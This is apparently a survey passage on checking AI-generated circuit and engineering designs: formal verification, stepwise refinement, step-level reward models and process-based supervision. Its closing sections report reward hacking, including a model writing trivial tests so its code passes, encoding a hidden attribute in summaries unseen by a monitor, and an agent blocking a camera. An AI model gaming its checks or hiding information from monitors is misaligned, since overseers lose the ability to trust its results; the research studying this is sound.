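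Research on engineers has so far addressed related questions. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) found that how AI-generated designs are presented to engineers, such as in pictures or performance figures, affects which ones they choose, but it did not test explanations. Gass and Lucietto (2026), in *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making*, describe a single case, the wiring of a heat pump in a house. An AI recommended wire and circuit breakers that would suit a typical home. When the designer challenged it using the equipment's nameplate and the American electrical code, it switched to thicker wire, two-pole breakers and wiring suitable for outdoor use. These corrections depended on the designer knowing which constraints the AI had missed.

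Gass and Lucietto justify the thicker wire by adding 25% to the minimum current rating on the nameplate, which was 22 A for the larger unit. That rating normally includes such an allowance already, so they may have counted it twice. The error would be on the safe side, and a reader can spot it only because the justification includes the numbers.

A direct test would give engineers designs with planted faults, along with either a fluent rationale or a load path. If the load path raised the share of faults found from 50% to 70%, the test would need a little over 90 engineers for each explanation, each reviewing one faulty design, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some faults should lie outside the load path, because the load path might draw attention away from them. The test would also need sound designs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault. *Justified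 or Just Convincing?* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to curb over-reliance often failed because they made people accept fewer wrong answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

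## Proving circuit designs correct, as a whole and step by step

Human reviewers and physical tests examine a limited number of cases. For digital circuits, a program can often check every case, because each signal is either 0 or 1 and each gate computes a fixed logical function of its inputs. A question such as "can this output ever be wrong?" can then be written as a logical formula, and programs called logic solvers can work out whether any combination of 0s and 1s makes the formula true.

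### Covering every input

Suppose a circuit computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c), which takes three gates, and a language model proposes a AND (b OR c), which takes two. To compare them, a program connects both circuits to the same inputs and feeds their outputs into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its inputs differ. Engineers call this arrangement a miter. A logic solver then looks for values of a, b and c that make the miter output 1.

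If a is 0, both circuits output 0. If a is 1, both output b OR c. The miter can therefore never output 1, so the circuits are equivalent. The first case dealt with four of the eight input combinations at once. Logic solvers use shortcuts like this to handle circuits with far too many combinations to try one by one.

Now suppose the model had written a AND (b XOR c). This differs from the original only when all three inputs are 1. A tester who tried four of the eight input combinations at random would have an even chance of missing the fault, while the logic solver would return a = b = c = 1 as a counterexample.

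Most circuits also have registers, which store bits from one clock cycle to the next, so their outputs depend on earlier inputs. A logic solver can check every sequence of inputs up to some number of cycles, but a fault might appear after that. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for model-written circuits, gives this kind of bounded guarantee. A proof by induction covers any number of cycles by showing that a property holds when the circuit starts, and that if it holds in one cycle, it holds in the next.

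Registers also make two designs harder to compare. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (2014) explains that early equivalence checkers worked only on designs whose stored states matched. Checkers without this restriction became important as design tools began to optimise how circuits store information.

### Where the 44.2% figure comes from

In *RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 44.2% of the model-written circuits that had passed all of a benchmark's tests failed formal verification. Li, Mandell and Pan (2026) cite this finding in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*.

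Jin and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write designs for RTLLM v2, a benchmark of 50 small designs that average 46 lines of code, and took the ones that passed the benchmark's own tests. A program called Yosys converted each of these, and the benchmark's reference design for the same task, into a network of gates. JasperGold, a commercial verification tool, then compared the two networks and found that they were not equivalent in 44.2% of cases.

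Weak tests are part of the explanation. RTLLM v2's tests run 96% of the lines of the reference code on average, but running a line once doesn't try it with every value. A tester could run the only line of the faulty XOR circuit several times without setting all three inputs to 1. Jin and colleagues' own, harder benchmark has tests that run every line of the reference designs. GPT-4-Turbo passed these tests in 9.4% of its attempts but passed the equivalence check in 4.4%. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 were 12.8% and 10.8%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 13.3% on both, although it made only one attempt at each task.

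The 44.2% comes from a single model, now several generations old. It also counts any difference from the reference as a failure, even where the request leaves the behaviour open. For example, if a request doesn't specify what a divider should output when the divisor is 0, two correct designs may give different outputs in that case. Li, Mandell and Pan found defects in 8 of the 50 problems in a later version of the same benchmark, three of which had ambiguous requests. The share of faulty designs was therefore probably below 44.2%, but Jin and colleagues do not report how many failures were genuine faults.

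### Proving a finished design

Equivalence checking needs something to compare the design with. Chip companies often have a reference model, a program in C or C++ that computes the right outputs without describing any hardware. *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a program to guide language models as well as to check their output. A compiler's analysis splits the C program into its functions, and a language model writes a circuit for each one, starting with the functions that depend on no others. An equivalence checker compares each circuit with its function. If they differ, the language model receives a simplified counterexample and patches the circuit's code.

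The team tried this on floating-point arithmetic units, the largest of which took more than 1,000 lines of circuit code. First attempts often failed, but for every part of every design, most runs succeeded within 20 rounds of repair. The top-level circuits passed at the first attempt more often than the parts beneath them, apparently because the model could build on parts it had already proved. However, a mistake in the C program would reappear in the circuit, and the proof would still succeed.

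Many new designs have no reference model, but engineers can instead write assertions about the circuit and use a logic solver to prove them. In *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (Tran, 2026), the circuit is a small arithmetic unit that should compute a OR b for one of its instructions but computes a AND b. GPT-4o wrote five assertions from the specification, and the solver found inputs that violated the OR assertion. GPT-4o then changed one character, and the solver proved the corrected circuit. This worked in all five runs, each taking about 17 seconds.

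Five other designs never passed. In one, the specification described a circuit that serves its users in turn, which requires memory, but listed it as having none. The model wrote assertions that matched the description, so no circuit without memory could have satisfied them.

A proof can also succeed for the wrong reason. Tran found that Yosys silently discarded assertions attached through one of its standard commands. The verification tool then reported a pass for a faulty circuit because it had nothing left to check. When Tran placed the same assertions directly in the circuit's code, the tool found the fault.

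An assertion of the form "if P happens, Q must follow" holds trivially if P can never happen. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) therefore count a proof only if the tool confirms that P can happen. They planted faults in four parts of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and kept 68 that changed the circuit's behaviour during the standard tests without making any test fail. For one part, the test software ignored any pulse whose period differed from the expected one, so it could never report a wrong period. A language model that read the specification and the recorded signals detected the effects of 55 of the 68 faults. For 41 of them, the team obtained an assertion that failed on the faulty circuit and held non-trivially on the original.

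Weak assertions are harder to notice. For the arithmetic unit, the logic solver could prove "if both inputs are 0, the result is 0", and the condition does occur, but the assertion would also hold if the unit computed AND instead of OR. Mutation testing can expose this weakness. A program plants small faults in a correct circuit, such as replacing OR with AND, and counts how many the assertions catch.

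In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to assertions that six models had written from the specifications of 83 designs. On average, GPT-5.2 wrote 30 usable assertions per design, and JasperGold proved 22 of them on the correct circuit. The proven assertions caught only about 10% of the planted faults, and those from the other models caught between 5% and 12%. Combining three runs of the same model raised the best result to 18.5%.

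Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, show a language model the faults that its assertions missed and ask it for stronger assertions. The final assertions caught at least 90% of the valid faults on six of seven designs. On the seventh, a memory controller, they caught 37%, because some planted timing faults had no visible effect within the cycles that the proof covered.

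These higher rates aren't comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, partly because the models could see the circuit code when they first wrote the assertions. Seeing the code makes it easier to write assertions that fit the circuit, but the model may also copy a fault in the code into the assertion as if it were intended, as Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*.

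### Proving each step of the design

Li, Mandell and Pan prove a circuit correct while they build it. Their method, stepwise refinement, dates from work on software in the 1970s. It starts from a formal contract, which specifies what the circuit must do but not how, and replaces the contract piece by piece with code. Each new version may allow only behaviour that the previous version allowed, so the finished code still satisfies the contract. The method never became common in hardware because people had to guide every step. Li, Mandell and Pan use a language model to do most of the guiding.

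At each step, the model makes a design decision by filling in a template called a refinement law. The template produces a proof obligation, a statement that must be true for the decision to be safe. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, tries to prove it. If Dafny succeeds, a separate program called the refinement engine changes the design accordingly. The model never edits the design itself, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the design violate its contract. The system has 26 basic refinement laws and 11 that combine common sequences of them.

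A contract has the form

w : [pre, dur, post] | env.

Here w lists the signals that may change, pre describes the start, dur must hold throughout, post must hold at the end, and env describes the assumed behavior of the circuit's surroundings. Contracts for ordinary programs usually need only conditions for the start and end, but a circuit may run indefinitely, so Li, Mandell and Pan added dur.

Their worked example finds the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers in the registers a and b. The main clause of the contract is

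dur: gcd(a, b) = gcd(a₀, b₀),

where a₀ and b₀ are the starting values. The end condition is "false" because the circuit never stops. If the registers ever become equal, their common value must be the answer, since the greatest common divisor of a number and itself is that number. The contract doesn't mention any method of calculation.

The main steps are:

| The model's design decision | What Dafny must prove | What the engine then does |
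|---|---|---|
| Use one process, with an invariant (a condition that always holds) made from pre and dur | The invariant holds at the start and implies dur | Reduces the endless process to one clock cycle that must preserve the invariant |
| Treat a > b, a < b and a = b separately | These cases cover every possibility | Creates three branches |
| When a > b, replace a with a − b | The invariant still holds, and a + b has decreased | Writes a′ := a − b |

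In the last row, a′ means the value that a will have in the next cycle. The proof is that any number that divides both a and b also divides a − b, and any number that divides both a − b and b also divides a. The pairs (a, b) and (a − b, b) therefore have the same common divisors, including the greatest. The sum of the registers falls from a + b to a. The model proposed this falling sum to show that the circuit makes progress, because a sum of positive whole numbers can't fall forever.

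The second branch works the same way with a and b exchanged. In the third, where a and b are equal, the registers already hold the answer, so nothing changes. The finished program therefore subtracts the smaller register from the larger one in every clock cycle and stores the result in the larger register, until the two are equal.

The registers go from (48, 18) to (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and finally (6, 6). The greatest common divisor of each pair is 6, and the sum falls from 66 to 48, 30, 18 and 12.

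Some decisions lead to a dead end. Suppose that, before splitting the problem into branches, the model requires the sum to fall in every cycle. This is impossible once the registers are equal. From (6, 6), for example, any other pair of positive numbers whose greatest common divisor is 6 has a larger sum. Dafny finds a counterexample with a = b, and the engine goes back to the version before the decision. The model then splits the problem first and requires the sum to fall only while the registers differ. For each open decision, the model offers several ranked proposals, so the engine has alternatives to return to.

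Finally, a rule-based translator converts the program into a standard circuit language such as Verilog. It links each line to the decision that produced it and, through the contract, to the original requirement. An engineer who wonders why the circuit subtracts b from a can look up the step and its proof. Unlike a self-explanation, this record reliably shows how the design came about, because the engine built the circuit from the recorded decisions. But it doesn't show why the model preferred subtraction to another method.

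Dafny's proof covers the program before translation. Li, Mandell and Pan do not describe a proof of the translator, so users have to trust it, along with Dafny and the refinement laws.

### Results on three benchmarks

Li, Mandell and Pan tested the method on 236 problems from VerilogEval, RTLLM and ChipBench, with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon as the language models. They first audited the problems and set aside 26 with defects that affected the verdict. The table below compares the method with a single request to the model and with MAGE, a multi-agent system that writes and runs its own tests. None of the three methods had access to the benchmarks' tests. Each cell gives the Flash result, then the Argon result.

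| Method | VerilogEval (152) | RTLLM (42) | ChipBench (16) | All sound problems (210) | Tokens for all 236 problems (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 145 / 147 | 39 / 39 | 14 / 14 | 198 / 200 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| MAGE | 150 / 150 | 39 / 37 | 14 / 15 | 203 / 202 | 7.9 / 4.4 |
| Stepwise refinement | 149 / 149 | 39 / 38 | 14 / 14 | 202 / 201 | 4.8 / 2.6 |

Stepwise refinement passed barely more tests than a single request, though the models may have seen some of these benchmarks' solutions in training, which would help a single request most. It used roughly six times as many tokens with Flash and thirteen times as many with Argon, but it also gives the engineer a proof and a record of the design decisions. Proving in Dafny took only 4% of the combined model and proof time with Flash and 13% with Argon. Without the 11 combined laws, the derivations took 2.1 times as many steps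 and 5.1 times as much Dafny time.

The method failed on eight sound problems with Flash and nine with Argon. Li, Mandell and Pan trace two failures to a type of storage element that their language doesn't support, but they don't break down the rest by cause. When they added the behaviour expected by the tests to each request, the number of passes rose slightly, to 205 with Flash and 204 with Argon, which suggests that some of the original contracts were incomplete.

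The defective problems show that the proof ties a design to the request rather than to the tests. Nearly half of ChipBench's 30 problems were defective, compared with 4 of VerilogEval's 156. In nine problems across the benchmarks, the request asked for one behaviour and the tests expected another, so only a design that departed from the request could pass. With access to the tests, MAGE passed eight of the nine with Argon. Stepwise refinement passed none when it worked from the original requests, and six when the team rewrote the requests to agree with the tests. Its designs followed their contracts with both the original and the rewritten requests.

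### From the request to the contract

Dafny can't check whether the contract matches what someone wanted, because the request is in ordinary language. For example, a circuit that never changes its registers also satisfies the greatest-common-divisor contract, since the greatest common divisor of two fixed numbers stays the same. To keep the example short, Li, Mandell and Pan left out the requirement that the registers eventually become equal, and dealt with progress separately through the falling sum. If the model hadn't proposed that sum, a useless circuit could have met every proof obligation.

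A program checks each contract for syntax errors, and Dafny confirms that its clauses are consistent and constrain every output and register. These checks would not rule out the do-nothing circuit, because the contract does constrain both registers. A language model then compares the original request with an ordinary-language translation of the contract, and an engineer may review the contract before refinement begins. Li, Mandell and Pan acknowledge that the method still relies on engineers for this, and they do not report how often the model's judgement was wrong.

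The closest evidence on such judgements comes from *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which asked 12 models whether each of 228 small circuits, half of them faulty, matched its plain-language specification. The best model judged 97.4% of the circuits correctly. Eleven models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty circuits, but the share of correct circuits rejected ranged from 2% to 59% across models. A model that raises many false alarms about contracts would cause needless rewriting, and engineers might start to ignore it.

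Mahmud also compared real faults from model-written code with faults that a program planted in the same 42 designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 planted ones, so a test with planted faults would overstate how well a reviewer catches real ones. Contracts may be even harder to judge, because the error may be a missing clause.

*Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (Cunha, 2026) shows what can happen when a formal requirement leaves too much out. The designs are rules that coordinate parts of a software system. In one application, messages that a program fails to process go into a "dead" queue, and some messages have a "sensitive" label. People often copy dead messages to less protected storage, so the formal requirement was that no dead message may have that label.

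GPT-5.5 wrote rules for this application three times, and a checker verified the result each time. In two runs, the rules satisfied the requirement by removing the sensitive label from any dead message. In the third, they stopped anyone from labelling a dead message as sensitive, so the data stayed in the queue unmarked. Cunha judged all three designs implausible. For two other applications, all six designs were plausible, but no two designs for the same application were alike, so the formal requirement had left important choices to the model.

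As a remedy, Cunha adds scenarios, short sequences of events that the user marks as allowed or forbidden. A checker can test each design against them automatically. With a small first set of scenarios, GPT-5.5 produced the intended design in all three runs for 10 of 12 variants of the applications, compared with 8 when it was given instructions in ordinary language. After one revision, the scenarios worked for all 12 variants and the instructions for 11.

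Scenarios can also mislead the model. In one variant, the system should have retried all the other dead messages, but the examples contained only two, so the model wrote a rule that applied only when there were exactly two. In this study, "verified" means checked only for cases with at most three objects of each type and at most ten steps.

The same idea would help with the greatest-common-divisor circuit. A user could add the scenario "start with 48 and 18, and within ten cycles both registers hold 6", which the do-nothing circuit would fail. Even when a proof covers every input, a few ordinary tests are worth keeping to check the contract.

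Another way to find gaps in a contract is to derive several designs from it and compare them. Li, Mandell and Pan had their system look for choices that the contract left open and produce five varied designs for each defective problem. On the ambiguous problems, at least two of the five behaved differently, which shows that the contract doesn't settle something. A stricter test is possible, but it needs a working circuit to compare against, so it can't be used on a new design. *SpecLoop* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes a specification of an existing circuit, another rebuilds the circuit from the specification alone, and an equivalence checker compares the copy with the original.

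### What a digital proof leaves out

A proof about logic assumes that every signal has settled at 0 or 1 before the clock ticks. If the subtraction a − b takes 1.2 nanoseconds and the clock ticks every nanosecond, the register may store a wrong number even though the logic is right. Heat can slow the gates enough to cause this in a circuit that works when cool. Engineers check timing separately by analyzing the delays along each path. Zheng and colleagues list further checks on the layout, power supply and interference between signals, followed by tests of the finished chips, which can reveal manufacturing defects. In an extreme case, copies of Thompson's evolved circuit with the same logic didn't work at all.

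Size limits what can be proved in practice, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. Two 8-bit registers have 65,536 states, and 1,000 bits have about 10³⁰¹. Logic solvers don't check the states one by one, but they can still run out of time. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments, the widely used solver Z3 timed out on three of nine proofs that others completed. Engineers can split a large design into parts and prove each one, as in *FormalRTL*, if they can state what each part must do.

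Analogue and mechanical designs rarely allow proofs of this kind. A digital gate turns a slightly low voltage back into a clean 1, so small disturbances disappear at each stage and a proof can leave them out. In an amplifier or a beam, small disturbances pass through and affect the result. Quantities in these designs also vary continuously, so there is no finite list of states to check.

Proofs are still possible where a simple formula describes the behaviour. Sag is proportional to load, so the 6 m steel beam that passed its sag check under 20 kN per metre also passes under every smaller uniform load. The stent and the pixelated radio chips have no comparable formula, and their solvers compute one shape under one set of conditions at a time. Even for the beam, the proof assumes that the steel has its stated stiffness and that the supports don't move, and someone has to confirm both by measurement.

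## Rewarding and checking the steps of a model's reasoning

Most engineering arguments contain steps that no logic solver can prove. For example, whether the wind load is 400 N depends on the site, and whether two bolts are enough depends on what else might pull on them. But a person or another model can judge such steps one at a time. AI developers use these judgements to train models and to catch mistakes in the models' answers.

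### Rewarding results or rewarding steps

Suppose a model checks the antenna bracket with its bolts 100 mm apart and, in the second step, writes the stress in the arm as 7.5 MPa instead of 75 MPa. Both values are well below the limit, so the error doesn't change the conclusion.

| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| The moment at the wall is 400 × 0.5 = 200 N·m | Right | Right |
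| The stress in the arm is 7.5 MPa, below 235 MPa | Right | Wrong |
| The pull on the upper bolt is 200 / 0.1 = 2,000 N, below 3,000 N | Right | Wrong |
| The bracket can carry the antenna's weight | Right | Wrong |

Under outcome supervision, every step takes the label of the final answer. Under process supervision, a step counts as right only if it and all the steps before it are right. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used both kinds of label to train reward models, which are language models that predict the label of a new step. After t steps, the two kinds of reward model estimate

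outcome: P(the final answer will be right, given steps 1 to t)

process: P(steps 1 to t are all right).

A program can produce outcome labels by comparing answers with an answer key. People produced the process labels by marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

The model that solves the problems then trains on solutions selected using these signals. In the simplest outcome method, it writes 96 solutions to each problem and trains on those with the right final answer. These would include the bracket solution, despite its slip. In the process method, the model writes 96 versions of the next step, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and continues from there. A good process reward model would have discarded the version with 7.5 MPa. The model then trains on the finished solutions.

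### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues compared the methods on school arithmetic problems and found that the final answers were about equally accurate. Models trained on final answers got 23.5% of them wrong, compared with 22.3% for models trained to imitate human solutions. Using reward models to choose among the solutions lowered these error rates to 16.6% and 14.8%.

The models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, 12.4% of those from the best model that had learned only from final answers contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8% of those from the model trained with process feedback. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. They fall to 2.1% and 0.5% if only errors found by both raters count, and rise to 22.8% and 7.1% if errors found by either rater count.

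A reward model trained on outcomes closed much of this gap. When the solving model learned from its scores instead of directly from the answer key, the share of solutions with a wrong step fell to 5.5%. Oddly, the reward model's predictions agreed better with the process labels than with the outcome labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their problems, whose answers were whole numbers. Faulty reasoning rarely reaches the right number, so the model may have learned to predict right answers by spotting wrong steps. A pass-or-fail verdict on a bracket is much easier to get right by luck, so spotting wrong steps would probably be a less reliable way to predict whether the verdict is right.

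Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that on harder mathematics, rewarding individual steps had a clearer advantage. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. A reward model trained on the step labels picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained only on whether final answers were correct. The most common answer was right for 69.6%.

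This comparison isn't quite fair because the two reward models had different training data. The outcome set was about ten times as large, and the process set was deliberately chosen to include many persuasive wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large process-trained model in place of human labellers. Process supervision again did better at every training set size. Their closest test to engineering was a recent American school physics exam, on which the three methods got 39, 35 and 37 of the 45 questions right, but that is too few questions to show which method is better.

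### Step labels without human labellers

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, and few people could label the steps of an antenna design. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common substitute. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of those attempts that reach the right answer.

This score measures whether a step leads to right answers, not whether the step is true. After the slip in the bracket calculation, nearly every attempt would still conclude that the bracket is strong enough, so the false step would score close to 1. Automatic labels of this kind therefore share the main weakness of outcome supervision.

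Many newer reward models write out their reasons before they judge a step, including one type in *ScalePRM* (2025), which needs no answer key for training. An engineer can check these reasons, although they are self-explanations too. Learned reward models are also still vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes learned reward models as more vulnerable to this than simple step scores computed from final results.

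According to *PRO-Step* (2026), most of this research still concerns formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is right. *PRO-Step* trains a checker for answers based on retrieved documents. The checker judges whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether the documents support it. Design arguments need both judgements. Logic is enough to show that 75 is less than 235, but the claim that a particular steel yields at 235 MPa needs support from a standard or a test certificate.

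### How errors in steps add up

If each of n steps has an independent chance e of being wrong, they are all right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For twenty steps with a 2% error each, this is 67%. If a checker catches and repairs a share c of the errors, the probability becomes

[1 − e·(1 − c)]ⁿ.

With c = 90%, it is 96%. The checker also allows much longer arguments. An argument becomes more likely than not to contain an error at 347 steps with the checker, compared with 35 steps without it.

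The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose the checker also flags 5% of correct steps, about one in each twenty-step argument, and the model makes a tenth of these wrong when it tries to repair them. The chance that all twenty steps are right then falls from 96% to 87%.

The calculation also assumes that the checker's misses are independent of the model's mistakes. A model and its checker may both treat a stronger grade of steel as stiffer, especially if they learned from similar text. Suppose the model makes an error in 2% of steps, a quarter of those errors come from misconceptions that the checker shares, and the checker catches 90% of the rest. The remaining error rate per step is 0.5% + 0.15% = 0.65%, and the chance that all twenty steps are right is 88%. Adding a second checker with the same misconceptions raises that chance only to 90%. If the two checkers' misses were independent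 and neither shared the model's misconceptions, the chance would be 99.6%.

The checker will also miss a misread span if it sees only the argument and not the original request.

The calculation fails completely when every written step is right but a necessary step is missing, as when the bracket's load path left out the wind. If a model leaves out an important load in 5% of its designs, even perfect checking of the steps it wrote can't raise the share of sound arguments above 95%.

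Some scoring methods favour omissions. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, and *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) does the same. If the checker is 98% sure of every step, a four-step load path scores 0.92. Adding a correct fifth step about wind lowers the score to 0.90, so a search for the highest score would select the version without wind. Averaging the step scores avoids this but hides serious errors. Nineteen steps at 0.99 and one at 0.05 have an average of 0.94 and a product of 0.04.

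One remedy is to require a step in which the model lists every load it considered and states that no others matter. A reviewer can compare that list with a design code or the site. If the model left out a load that matters, its argument then contains a false statement, which a checker has some chance of catching.

### Checking equations as the model writes them

Some checks take little enough computation to run while the model is still reasoning. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026), a program picks out each equation as a language model writes it, and a computer algebra system calculates both sides, trying several values for any symbols. If the two sides differ, the program deletes everything after the faulty line and adds a note, worded as if the model had written it, that gives the two values and says the step will be redone. The model then continues from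 the note. The program interrupts the model at most three times per problem.

Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and needs no second language model. Elimelech and colleagues tested it on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each:

| Model | Right answers without checks | Right answers with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |
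| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The models wrote only 6–7% more text. Nearly all of the gain came from answers in which the program had found an error, as we would expect if the checks caused it. For the largest model, most of the gain came from problems that it solved on some attempts but not on others. The checks can prevent mistakes in problems the model is able to solve, but they can't supply knowledge it lacks.

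The program found a false equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and the models recovered in 21% to 51% of these cases. It also interrupted many answers that would have been right anyway. It flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 37.6% were wrong without checks and the program could find a false equation in at most 72% of those. About half of the flagged answers must therefore have been right in the end. The model had presumably corrected its own slip in some of them, and in others the program may have rejected an equation that was true under the problem's assumptions, which the program doesn't read.

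For the first version of the bracket, the program should catch "200 / 0.04 = 2,000", the error that made an overloaded bolt look safe. It would miss many other engineering mistakes because it skips any equation with a single symbol on one side, to avoid treating definitions as claims, and many engineering formulas have this form. If a model wrote I = w·t³/6 for the beam's second moment of area, instead of dividing by 12, the program would ignore the error. Elimelech and colleagues suggest also checking units, but they have not tried it. A unit check would catch t² in place of t³ but not 6 in place of 12.

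The program also can't check whether a calculation starts from the right premises or answers the right question. But it doesn't have a language model's misconceptions, so it is less likely to miss the same errors as a model that reviews the whole argument.

### Training solutions that a weaker checker can follow

A checker is useful only if it can follow the argument. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that rewarding a model only for right answers can make its arguments harder to follow. Their model became very good at school arithmetic, but late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

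The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which estimates whether a solution is right. The large model earns a reward for solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be right, but these must actually be right when it plays the helpful role and wrong when it plays the sneaky role. After each round, the verifier trains on solutions of both kinds, so it learns to reject the latest misleading ones. This is an important difference from the training that Wen and colleagues studied, in which a model learned to win approval but the judges weren't trained to resist being misled.

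Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became correct more often, and people judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the solutions of the original model, which was correct much less often. The flaws in the sneaky solutions became subtler and harder for people to spot, although the study that tested this had design faults. Such solutions could be useful for testing reviewers.

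The method worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the large model's training compute. When it had a ten-thousandth of the model's compute, training became unstable, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to judge the solutions at all. A verifier as large as the model did not become harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky role could predict its mistakes.

This training also reduced accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the easily checked solutions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the model trained only for right answers. To avoid this loss, Kim and Lee train one model to find right answers and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answers. The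 rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time and the originals 57.0%. A model trained with a version of the older method was right only 22.3% of the time, but Kim and Lee note that it could not reason before writing its solution, which may account for much of its poor score.

They did not test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check. Both studies also used small or older models and problems with known answers. For a design, a solver could replace the answer key, but this risks training the model on the solver's errors.

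A rewritten solution, like the beam calculation, can support a design without describing how the model chose it. But it helps only if a checkable argument exists, and some designs may have none that a person could follow.

### The case for supervising steps, and its price

So far, the reason to check steps has been to get more right answers. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), from the research organisation Ought, gives a different reason, which is safety. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they reward a measurable substitute. A more capable system will find more ways to score well on the substitute without doing what they wanted, as the search for solar panels did on a small scale. In the worst case, it might tamper with the measurement or mislead the people doing the measuring. If people instead approve each part of a system because they understand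 why it should work, the system has no final score to game.

Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that engineers already rely on such reasoning. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it consisted of well-understood modules and its deployment followed a well-understood plan. The same approach would let AI help with tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as policies with effects decades away. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that training a whole system on its final results nearly always does better on any single measure, and has repeatedly won out in the history of machine learning.

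Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), argues that process-based supervision could reduce an AI's capability too much to be practical. He criticises a version put forward by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, in which an AI thinks in isolation and proposes one step. A person sometimes judges how good the step looks before anyone carries it out, and only this judgement trains the AI. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid rewarding harmful actions that happened to produce good results. But he argues that the AI would learn to propose whatever looks best to the person judging it, which may not be what advances the project.

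In one of the essay's examples, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. That could be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell, and would have to prefer it to thousands of others that sound just as reasonable. If an auditor's ratings have a typical error of s, the most overrated of 1,000 useless proposals will look about 3.2s better than it is. A useful proposal has to be better than the useless ones by roughly that much to have an even chance of being rated highest.

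In another example, an AI working on a cheaper laser sensor for cars proposes buying a $225 safety standard because it is unsure of one of the rules. The auditor can't see whether the AI is really unsure, so the training rewards purchases that sound informative. Byrnes also expects an AI trained this way to miss good actions whose reasons people can't follow, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37" in Go, which experts at first took for a mistake.

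Byrnes cautions that there might be no drawback, or even a benefit, for the AI of 2023, and that the argument assumes a particular design for future AI that may not resemble language models.

### MONA's experiments

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested the idea that Byrnes described. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose step i so as to maximise

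rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

the reward for that step plus all later rewards up to the last step T. In MONA, it maximises only

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on, made without seeing what happens. The model can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. Ordinary process supervision doesn't guarantee this. Even if every step has its own reward, training may still credit an early step with rewards that it made easier to earn later.

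In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and another for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests. An engineering agent that chose its own load cases would have the same incentive to choose easy ones, since even a weak beam can pass them.

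In the second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, and a monitor almost never detected this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

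The third was a simple grid game in which a player could block a camera and then score twice. The player learned this trick when trained with a longer horizon, but not when trained to look only one step ahead. With the right horizon, even a poor overseer could be good enough in this game.

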